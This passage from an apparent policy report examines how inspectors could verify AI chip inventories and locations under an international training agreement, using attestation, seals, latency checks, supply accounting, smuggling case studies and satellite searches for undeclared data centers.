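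Sampling from the declared list can detect only declared chips that are missing. To detect undeclared chips, inspectors also have to pick places on the floor at random and check that the chips there are on the list. They need access to the whole building, because the sample provides no evidence about what is in a hall the operator has closed.

### Proving that a chip is the right chip

A serial number label is weak evidence that a declared chip is present. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with a smuggling scheme that allegedly involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. They suggest a quick screening by serial number, followed by cryptographic attestation, which lets a running chip prove its identity.

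Attestation relies on a private key, a secret number stored in each chip and unique to it. The inspector sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. An empty case cannot produce the signature, and a recording of an earlier reply would contain the wrong random number.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that the verifier pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to ship those chips within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would examine them. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and argue that it would hardly disrupt data centers, which already replace failed chips. It would need a registry, secure storage and staff who can recognise a chip with a swapped serial number.

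The method is meant to catch chips smuggled to another country, and it would work less well against a state that hides chips on its own territory. A secret site a few hours' drive from the declared one could deliver a requested chip within the 24-hour deadline. Each request would still take a chip out of the hidden training run and create a shipment that somebody might notice, but only a large number of requests would slow the run much.

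### Seals, cameras and repeat visits

A chip count goes out of date as soon as inspectors leave unless seals and cameras monitor the chips afterwards. A seal on a rack or server shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, while the chips inside keep working. Scher and Thiergart point out that such measures help detect tampering but do not prevent it. Repairs also break seals. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45 percent, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, or one every eight days. Someone has to witness or film each repair, or broken seals will soon stop being evidence of tampering.

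Weapons inspectors have long used cameras. The IAEA keeps them in tamper-indicating containers at nuclear sites, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled ones at stands for testing missile engines. For data centers, Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to be in view of at least one other, so that anyone who covers or moves it is recorded. They also want each camera to hold its own cryptographic key to show that the footage came from that device.

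Avellar and Grunewald worry mainly about fake video, because AI can now generate a convincing feed of a compliant server hall in real time. Inspectors can make faking harder by giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack. They could also use laser scanners to monitor the space around the chips, as nuclear inspectors do around guarded items, so that a cheat would have to fool the lasers and the cameras at once. Avellar and Grunewald still rate video checks below in-person visits.

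Visits also have to be unpredictable, because a state that knows the dates can bring the chips back for each visit. If visits come at random, on average once every 90 days, the chance of at least one during a 100-day training run is about 67 percent, but during a three-day run it is about 3 percent. Cameras at the loading doors matter more for short runs because thousands of chips have to leave the building before the run can start. Moving them takes trucks, staff and probably several days of work at both ends, which gives the verifier some warning.

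### Timing a reply from the chip

Attestation also makes it possible to check a chip's location without a visit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the usual method. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

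maximum distance = ½ × reply time × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a chip a request and receives the reply 2 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. Timing replies to several servers at known locations can narrow the area further.

The method can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that an operator can always delay a reply, so a slow answer does not rule out any location. A verifier should treat a chip that never answers quickly as unaccounted for. The same paper located chips to within 79 kilometres where servers were dense and 298 kilometres where they were sparse. Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private lines can make a chip look closer than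 it is if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with a large chipmaker's profits.

Locating a chip to within 79 kilometres is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, which is what export controls need, but it would not show that a Chinese or American chip had left its declared building for a secret one in the next town. The verifier could largely solve this problem by placing a landmark server inside the declared hall. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that the measurement can be very precise when the two devices are close together. But inspectors would then need access to install the server and some way to protect it, so the method would no longer be fully remote.

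The timing check also requires the chip to be running and connected. Chips in a crate or warehouse cannot respond, so a state could divert them on the way to a data center without the check detecting it.

### If someone extracts the key

The timing check locates whatever device signed the reply. If a state extracts a chip's private key, it can move the chip and leave another machine to answer in its place. The verifier would then receive prompt, correctly signed replies from the declared site. Scher and Thiergart consider existing chips probably insecure against the most capable states. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia's system for protecting the keys was not meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, which a state would have to every chip on its territory. But every chip has a different key, so a state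 hiding 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys, and whether that is practical depends heavily on how much money and effort each extraction takes.

One remedy is better physical protection, such as the secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure described by Scher and Thiergart, which would disable the chip if anyone tried to open the enclosure. They estimated that development would take one to two years, and that manufacturing the devices and fitting them to existing chips would take another year. The verifier would still have to find those chips, and each side would have to trust that the other had not built a secret weakness into the design.

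Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by manufacturing differences instead of a key. Their program makes a chip's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs slightly from chip to chip. They ran it 480 times on 24 Nvidia H200s and matched a run to the correct chip 98.8 percent of the time. When they used the better of two runs, they matched the correct chip every time. They say the method needs tests on many more chips, at different temperatures and after transport. If the 98.8 percent held at a site with 10,000 chips, single runs would misidentify about 120 of them.

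Speed is a bigger problem for locating chips this way. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel acknowledge that any variation in that time could hide the extra time a signal takes to travel farther. A 1 percent variation is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres and back. The fingerprint could help an inspector standing next to the chip well before it could replace the key in a remote check.

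### Laws and products that use location checks

Nvidia already sells a version of the timing check. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, runs on the customer's machines and estimates their location partly from how long they take to communicate with Nvidia's servers. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia would enable the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger security than earlier generations. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use the software so that the US Commerce Department could audit their chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, while millions of AI chips are in use worldwide.

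In early December 2026, no American law required such checks. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. The act may not lead to remote checks, however. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) reads the version that a House committee passed in March as allowing the department to choose "periodic" audits instead, within a year of enactment. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that these audits need not be random or at short notice, so a cheat could prepare for them.

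The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The November announcement suggests that the basic check works for customers who cooperate, which is much easier than making it work against a government with access to the chips.

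An agreement on training would need more than either the bill or the product offers. The bill covers chips that leave the United States, not those in American data centers or those made by Chinese companies. China and the United States would also have little reason to accept location reports from each other's chip companies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any method built into the chip. They expect states to be able to get around such methods until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart think more physical access can often make up for immature technology. Here, that would mean letting inspectors open the racks themselves.

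## Finding chips that were never declared

In 1991 Iran imported uranium without telling the IAEA. The shipment contained 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, and 400 kilograms each of two other uranium compounds. Iran kept it at an undeclared laboratory in Tehran. The IAEA repeatedly asked the supplier state about the transfer. Iran admitted the import in February 2003, after the supplier confirmed it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). The agency did not name the supplier, but a source identified it as China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed in Nuclear Reporting*.

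Iran argued that it had no duty to report such a small amount. The IAEA answered that the limit Iran cited applied only to advance notice of imports. Inspectors noticed that one hexafluoride cylinder was lighter than declared, and Iran blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kilograms. It later admitted using some of the gas in enrichment tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*.

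Iran kept the import secret for almost 12 years. Inspectors could not have discovered it by weighing the uranium that Iran had declared, and they likewise cannot find undeclared chips by sampling declared ones.

### Counting from the factory

A verifier can look for undeclared chips by starting with the companies that made them. Supply-side accounting compares the number of chips made with the number that somebody can account for:

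unexplained remainder = chips made − chips declared − documented losses

Documented losses are chips that broke or that their owners scrapped, with proof. Nobody has yet declared chips under an agreement, so Koopmanschap and Barten used the nearest substitute, a count by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them:

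20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the remaining chips to China. The other 3.36 million belong partly to smaller companies it could identify and partly to owners it could not. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

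The million is their judgement of how far more research would get, and it may understate what a verifier could miss. A verifier may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had traced only 15 percent of the chips, or about 3 million, to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites. A state could run a forbidden job on chips that belong to a well-known company.

A million chips, each matching an H100 and running at 40 percent utilization, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes and 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. No single state is likely to hold all of them, and many are probably doing ordinary work for small firms. Better bookkeeping would not be enough to rule out hidden sites. A site with 10,000 chips holds 0.05 percent of the world total, so a count accurate to 1 percent could still be off by 202,000 chips, enough for twenty such sites.

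Chip failures add to the uncertainty. If chips everywhere failed at the 0.45 percent a year that staff recorded at the American supercomputing center, about 91,000 of 20.2 million chips would fail each year. A state that only had to report failures could report working chips as dead, so the verifier should accept a loss only when inspectors have the dead chip.

The total also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the combined peak capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In November 2026 Epoch reported that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter alone. That is almost as many chips as Koopmanschap and Barten's entire unexplained remainder. Those TPUs were equivalent to 2 million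 H100s, so a verifier has to record the type of each chip as well as the number.

An agreement would need a chip balance for each country that includes imports and exports. The exporting and importing governments normally both record a shipment, so a verifier can compare their figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so a gap like this justifies questions but doesn't prove smuggling.

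Epoch could see the gap because Chinese customs had recorded the servers. Lawyers quoted in *Η «μαύρη αγορά» της AI* (in.gr, 2025), a Greek summary of a Financial Times investigation, say that buying and selling restricted Nvidia chips inside China is legal if the import duty is paid. A state breaking its own agreement would have a reason to keep such imports out of its statistics.

### What smugglers got away with

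The best evidence on how well this accounting works comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers must hide the chips' destination from the manufacturer and American officials, with far fewer resources than a state would have.

Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, was one of the three men whom American prosecutors charged over dummy servers in March 2026. Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be the final user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. The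 $2.5 billion covers purchases, and only the $510 million covers alleged diversion, as Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* notes.

The conspirators allegedly showed auditors thousands of non-working dummy servers. In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If all of them were dummies of eight-chip servers, the auditors recorded the buyer as holding nearly 17,000 chips that were somewhere else. Four months later, the group allegedly prepared some of the dummies for a US Commerce Department inspection, and a surveillance camera recorded the work.

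As the purchases grew, the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and a colleague in Taiwan allegedly worked to lift the holds. The colleague allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-center space. An electricity contract would have been a stronger test than a lease, because the power company keeps its own records and 17,000 chips need about 17 megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb.

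One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is still at large.

In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling chips. They received more than $50 million in transfers from China, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas' *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, about four months after Hsu began buying. In a separate case, an undercover agent watched workers at a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented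 company, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted nine people over 130 servers, which the group declared as bound for Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. The table also includes the American company Earthmade Computer, whose owner prosecutors charged in October 2026. Only the Houston figures and the conduct Sun admitted are backed by guilty pleas.

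| Case | When it ran | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | About October 2023 to December 2025 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Camera footage of dummy servers |
| Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | $160 million bought or attempted, about $50 million reached China | A stopped shipment and bank transfers |
| Earthmade Computer | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million | False end-user documents and $176 million from two Malaysian companies |
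| Taiwanese servers | Not published | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | Forged documents and shell companies |

The shortest scheme with published dates lasted about eight months. In that time, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could do about eighty times the computation needed to break the strictest proposed ban on training, but less than a tenth of the computation needed to break the loosest.

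A verifier's detection rate would probably be lower than these cases suggest. All the goods passed through the United States or Taiwan, where the authorities could seize equipment, follow payments and arrest people. If a state moved chips between two buildings on its own territory, no foreign customs officer would see them. Prosecutors also had years to build a case, while a verifier has to raise the alarm before the training run ends.

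Journalists and researchers have found other evidence by examining how the chips were sold and used. According to in.gr, the Financial Times examined dozens of sales contracts and company records in 2025 and estimated that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. Many came in ready-made racks of eight B200s that buyers could connect directly in a data center. In December 2025, The Information reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a model on thousands of chips that were dismantled abroad and brought into China, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such claims "far-fetched".

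Public records alone reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to find 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that C4ADS counted only chips identified in the records. At the roughly $30,000 a chip that the institutions paid, the Financial Times's $1 billion would buy about 33,000 chips, hundreds of times as many as C4ADS documented them buying.

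A finished model can also contain signs of which chips it was trained on. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, studied the weights (the numbers inside a trained model) that several Chinese companies had published. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that DePue found signs that some of the best-known models had been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. The chips may have been in a data center outside China. DePue's method needs the weights, which a state hiding a training run would be unlikely to publish.

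Black-market chip prices had doubled within months by mid-2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Nvidia argues that data centers built from smuggled parts make no technical or economic sense because it provides service only for authorised products, but the volume of sales suggests that many buyers disagree. A state that wanted one secret cluster could afford to pay double.

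### How much reached China

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary widely and measure different things. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported these figures in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). Part of the evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that the sellers claimed implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

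In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz gave a median estimate that diverted chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations supplied evidence for nearly 300,000. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assumed that China would smuggle in 276,000 chips in 2026, or 4 percent of what American chip companies planned to produce.

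The highest of these figures comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that restricted Nvidia hardware with a total power rating of more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China in recent years. SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count, but Tom's Hardware calculated that 1.5 gigawatts would correspond to about 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million of the older H200s.

| Estimate | Period | Range | Central figure |
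|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | 140,000 chips |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | None given | 276,000 chips (an assumption) |
| SemiAnalysis | Recent years | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

Investigators have found evidence for about 45 percent of the smuggled capacity if Epoch's median estimate is right, and for less than a fifth if the top of its range is right. These shares are estimates rather than measured detection rates, because Juniewicz had to assume how much smuggling goes unnoticed to estimate the total. Investigators who find evidence of a shipment have also not necessarily found the chips, and much of this evidence became public long after the chips had arrived.

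A broader estimate has the same weakness. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips China had bought legally, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad, and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. His colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing Chinese companies needed, and ChinaTalk published his almost identical total a day later. But Corvino had to guess that only 20 percent of the chips are working at any moment, and an error of one percentage point in that share would change his total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. Both acknowledge large uncertainties, and Corvino allows that the totals may agree only because their errors happened to match.

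An error of 186,000 H100-equivalents could hide more than eighteen 10,000-chip sites. Estimates of national totals therefore cannot show that a state has hidden nothing, but they can reveal a badly wrong declaration, such as one that lists a million H100-equivalents when every outside estimate exceeds two million.

### What a chip registry would cover

In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer had a record of the buyer, and false documents made that buyer look like the final user. A chip registry would keep tracking chips after the first sale. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which operators could not normally transfer a chip to anyone outside the system. Seven of the eight proposals they compare include a registry of chip locations, and six track production. Only two include measures to detect illegal chip trade.

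Besides a chip's movements, each entry would need its type, serial number and public key, which matches the private key inside the chip. The verifier would mainly look for chips that left the factory and never started work. In the Super Micro case, the servers were supposedly in storage, where nobody expected them to be running. The registry could give owners 60 days after delivery to install each chip in its declared rack and have it sign a random number there. Dummy servers could not have signed, so under that rule the buyer would have had to explain 17,000 chips with no signature within two months.

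The registry would also have to receive its data directly from chipmakers and packaging plants. In Iran's case, the IAEA had to ask the supplier repeatedly before it got an answer. Chip companies may be just as slow to report problems with their customers, and Nvidia still said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Routine reports of every sale would let the verifier spot a discrepancy without already suspecting one.

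A registry limited to AI accelerators would miss consumer graphics chips, which developers may one day use for forbidden training. Factories make so many of these chips that tracking each one would be a much larger task.

### Chips bought before the agreement

Older chips are a harder problem because they enter the registry through the state's own declaration. Rapid growth in production shrinks their share. If total capacity grows 2.6 times in a year, the portion made during that year is

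(2.6 − 1) ÷ 2.6 ≈ 62 percent

A registry that had covered every new chip since mid-2025 would have held about 62 percent of the world's capacity by mid-2026, if owners retired no chips. After a second year at the same growth rate, it would hold about 85 percent.

However, at a failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, 98 percent of the older chips in a hidden stock would still work after five years, though heavy use without the manufacturer's support might wear them out faster. And because thresholds would have to fall over time, a stock below the first threshold might exceed a later one.

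A verifier can reduce this gap by reconstructing past sales. Epoch, which had no power to demand records, traced 78 percent of chips to an owner. Inspectors with access to the ledgers of Nvidia, the server makers and the large cloud companies should be able to trace considerably more. Old records can still be useful, as they were 12 years after Iran's import. The agreement should require companies to preserve their sales records from the day negotiations begin, since a state expecting limits could buy chips through front companies during the negotiations.

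Some purchases will have left only false records, so the verifier would have to rely on people who know about them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence useful for every part of verification, including the search for hidden collections of chips, but they rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

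### Chips from home factories

A state could also try to make chips that no registry records. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. If falling thresholds made simpler chips useful, they expect that a secret factory for those chips would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

Unreported output from a known factory is a more realistic danger. China's SMIC makes dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Factories cut dies from silicon discs called wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies, and conservatively put SMIC's total capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month.

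Chips are harder to count inside a factory than outside it, because some of the dies on each wafer do not work. Suppose a plant processes 20,000 wafers a month with 60 dies on each, or 1.2 million dies in total. If inspectors know the share of working dies only to within 5 percentage points, a state could divert 60,000 dies a month without causing a discrepancy. Uranium accounting has a similar problem with measurement error, and a state could exploit the uncertainty about chips in the same gradual way. Inspectors could reduce the error by counting rejected dies before the factory destroys them, and by comparing output with deliveries of the high-bandwidth memory that finished chips need.

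Inspectors would also have to count parts in storage. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei relied on stockpiled TSMC dies to keep producing chips through 2024 and 2025, and would have made far fewer without them. If a registry covered only finished chips, a state could enter the agreement with large stocks of dies and memory and assemble them into chips later.

Chinese chips have been a poor substitute for foreign ones so far. Of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión. Training on them usually takes more time and engineering, the analyst Poe Zhao told AFP. A government might accept the extra time and work for a secret run, because using domestic chips would also leave the verifier with no foreign supplier to question. The IAEA learned of Iran's uranium from the country that sold it, but a state that made its own chips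 would hold the only sales records.

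## Searching for data centers that were never declared

Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant in tunnels inside a mountain near Qom, on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The plant's two halls have room for about 3,000 centrifuges, according to NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* estimated that that many centrifuges could make about one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium a year.

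Iran says it began building its enrichment plant near Qom in the second half of 2007. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* uses commercial satellite images to place the start between January 2006 and June 2007. On 21 September 2009 Iran mentioned a new plant in a letter to the IAEA but gave no details. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and the United Kingdom revealed the site. Iran had kept it secret for about two years by its own dates, and for up to three years and eight months by the satellite evidence.

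American agencies had watched the site for several years before they became highly confident, in 2009, that it was an enrichment plant. Satellite images from 2004 already showed tunnel entrances there.

An AI verifier would also have to find a suspicious building and then work out what is inside. The second task should be easier than it was at Fordow, because a large data center needs much more power and cooling than a small enrichment plant.

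### Starting with paper records

No verifier can inspect every building in a country, so the search has to start with a list of candidates. Epoch AI does something similar when it maps large AI data centers for a public database. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases, then look for permits. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application often gives the number and capacity of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. One search can also lead to other sites, as when the researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio.

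Developers often try to stay anonymous when planning data centers. Meta has used a holding company called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, still identified more than 500 planned American sites. But those developers were hiding from competitors and neighbours while dealing with local authorities. A government hiding a training run controls the authorities, so it could keep the permits secret or issue them for another kind of building.

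Purchases from foreign sellers leave records outside the state's control. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier ask data center suppliers for documents, because these buildings contain many specialised components besides AI chips. However, the sellers of chillers, transformers and generators also supply hospitals and factories, so their sales records are weaker evidence than records of chip sales.

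Inspectors could also look for undeclared data centers in electricity records. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than at night, while a data center draws a high and almost constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, though the estimate probably omits many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also use power around the clock, so a search of the records might produce a list of perhaps hundreds of places. A state could order its utility to withhold or falsify the records, so an agreement would need to give inspectors access to the meters as well as the bills.

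### What satellites can see

Analysts next examine the candidate sites in overhead images. Epoch AI's researchers look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts can identify the main features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres, but need sharper images to see the small fans on some chillers.

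Buying satellite images costs much less when paper records have narrowed the search to candidate sites. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to FAS. At $15 to $300 per square kilometre, one set of images covering a country of 500,000 square kilometres would cost $7.5 million to $150 million, while images of 1,000 candidate sites of one square kilometre each would cost $15,000 to $300,000.

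Even a vague lead can be enough to find a data center. When Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana.

The same images give a rough idea of a site's size. Researchers count the cooling units, estimate how much heat each one can remove, and convert the total into the computers' power use. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from its seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Errors are larger when researchers misidentify the equipment, as when they mistook air-cooled condensers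 at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

Some ordinary data centers lack the main clue, visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Substations and water-cooled chillers can also be indoors, and in China substations often are. Scher and Thiergart write that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. The verifier could deal with that by requiring states to declare every large data center, whatever its purpose.

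### Heat, and then a visit

Thermal images can help show whether a building is in use. Data centers tend to stay within a narrow temperature range all day because the chips and cooling run continuously. Scher and Thiergart rate infrared satellites as feasible within a year. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50-megawatt building at the Vineland Data Center in the United States that had all its cooling equipment and a reported start date of October 2025. A thermal check in 2026 led SynMax to conclude that the building was not operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so its account also promotes its product.

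Resolution limits what thermal satellites can detect. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) compares Landsat-8, an American government satellite, with HotSat-2, a commercial one. Each Landsat-8 thermal pixel covers 100 by 100 metres, five times the area of the 10,000-chip building that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, so the building's heat would blend with that of its surroundings. HotSat-2's pixels are 3.5 metres wide, and about 160 of them would cover the same building.

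Ordinary satellite images can sometimes show activity too. Researchers judged that one building at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating, partly because moving fans had left coloured streaks in an image, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*.

Drones and aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in much finer detail. But they need a country's permission to fly over it, and the states most able to build a large hidden site can also refuse permission. Ground sensors can pick up vibration and noise from cooling equipment, but they have to be near the suspected building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

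Inspection comes last because it takes the most time and goodwill, and every false alarm makes the next request harder. Suppose satellite images flag 1,000 buildings, and 5 percent of them also draw a steady load that their stated purpose doesn't explain. Inspectors would then have 50 buildings to visit. Their job would be simpler than at a declared data center, where they have to work out what the chips are computing. An undeclared hall with more chips than the agreement allows is a violation whatever its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors also check declared data centers for hidden rooms, since a state could put undeclared chips behind a wall.

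IAEA inspectors reached Fordow about a month after the disclosure. According to World Nuclear News' *Safeguards frustration*, they had access to all areas and found an enrichment plant in an advanced stage of construction, with no nuclear material inside. The site was therefore disclosed before it had enriched any uranium.

### A promising test with a small sample

The best published evidence on how small a data center satellites can find comes from a classifier Joshua Clymer built in 2025, a program that sorts satellite images by whether they show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Notes on the test images describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

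That pattern fits the change in cooling equipment at around 10 megawatts, but the test was too small to give a reliable detection rate. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites above 10 megawatts it included. If there were 20, a classifier that finds only 86 percent of such sites would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding all of them:

0.86^20 ≈ 0.05

The lower limit is just as uncertain. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could be anywhere in that range, or below 3.2 megawatts with a better classifier.

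A verifier would also need to know how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centers. In a country with a million buildings of roughly the right size, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 1,000 false leads. These could far outnumber the few real ones unless permits, power records or thermal images helped rule them out.

### How many of the world's chips researchers have located

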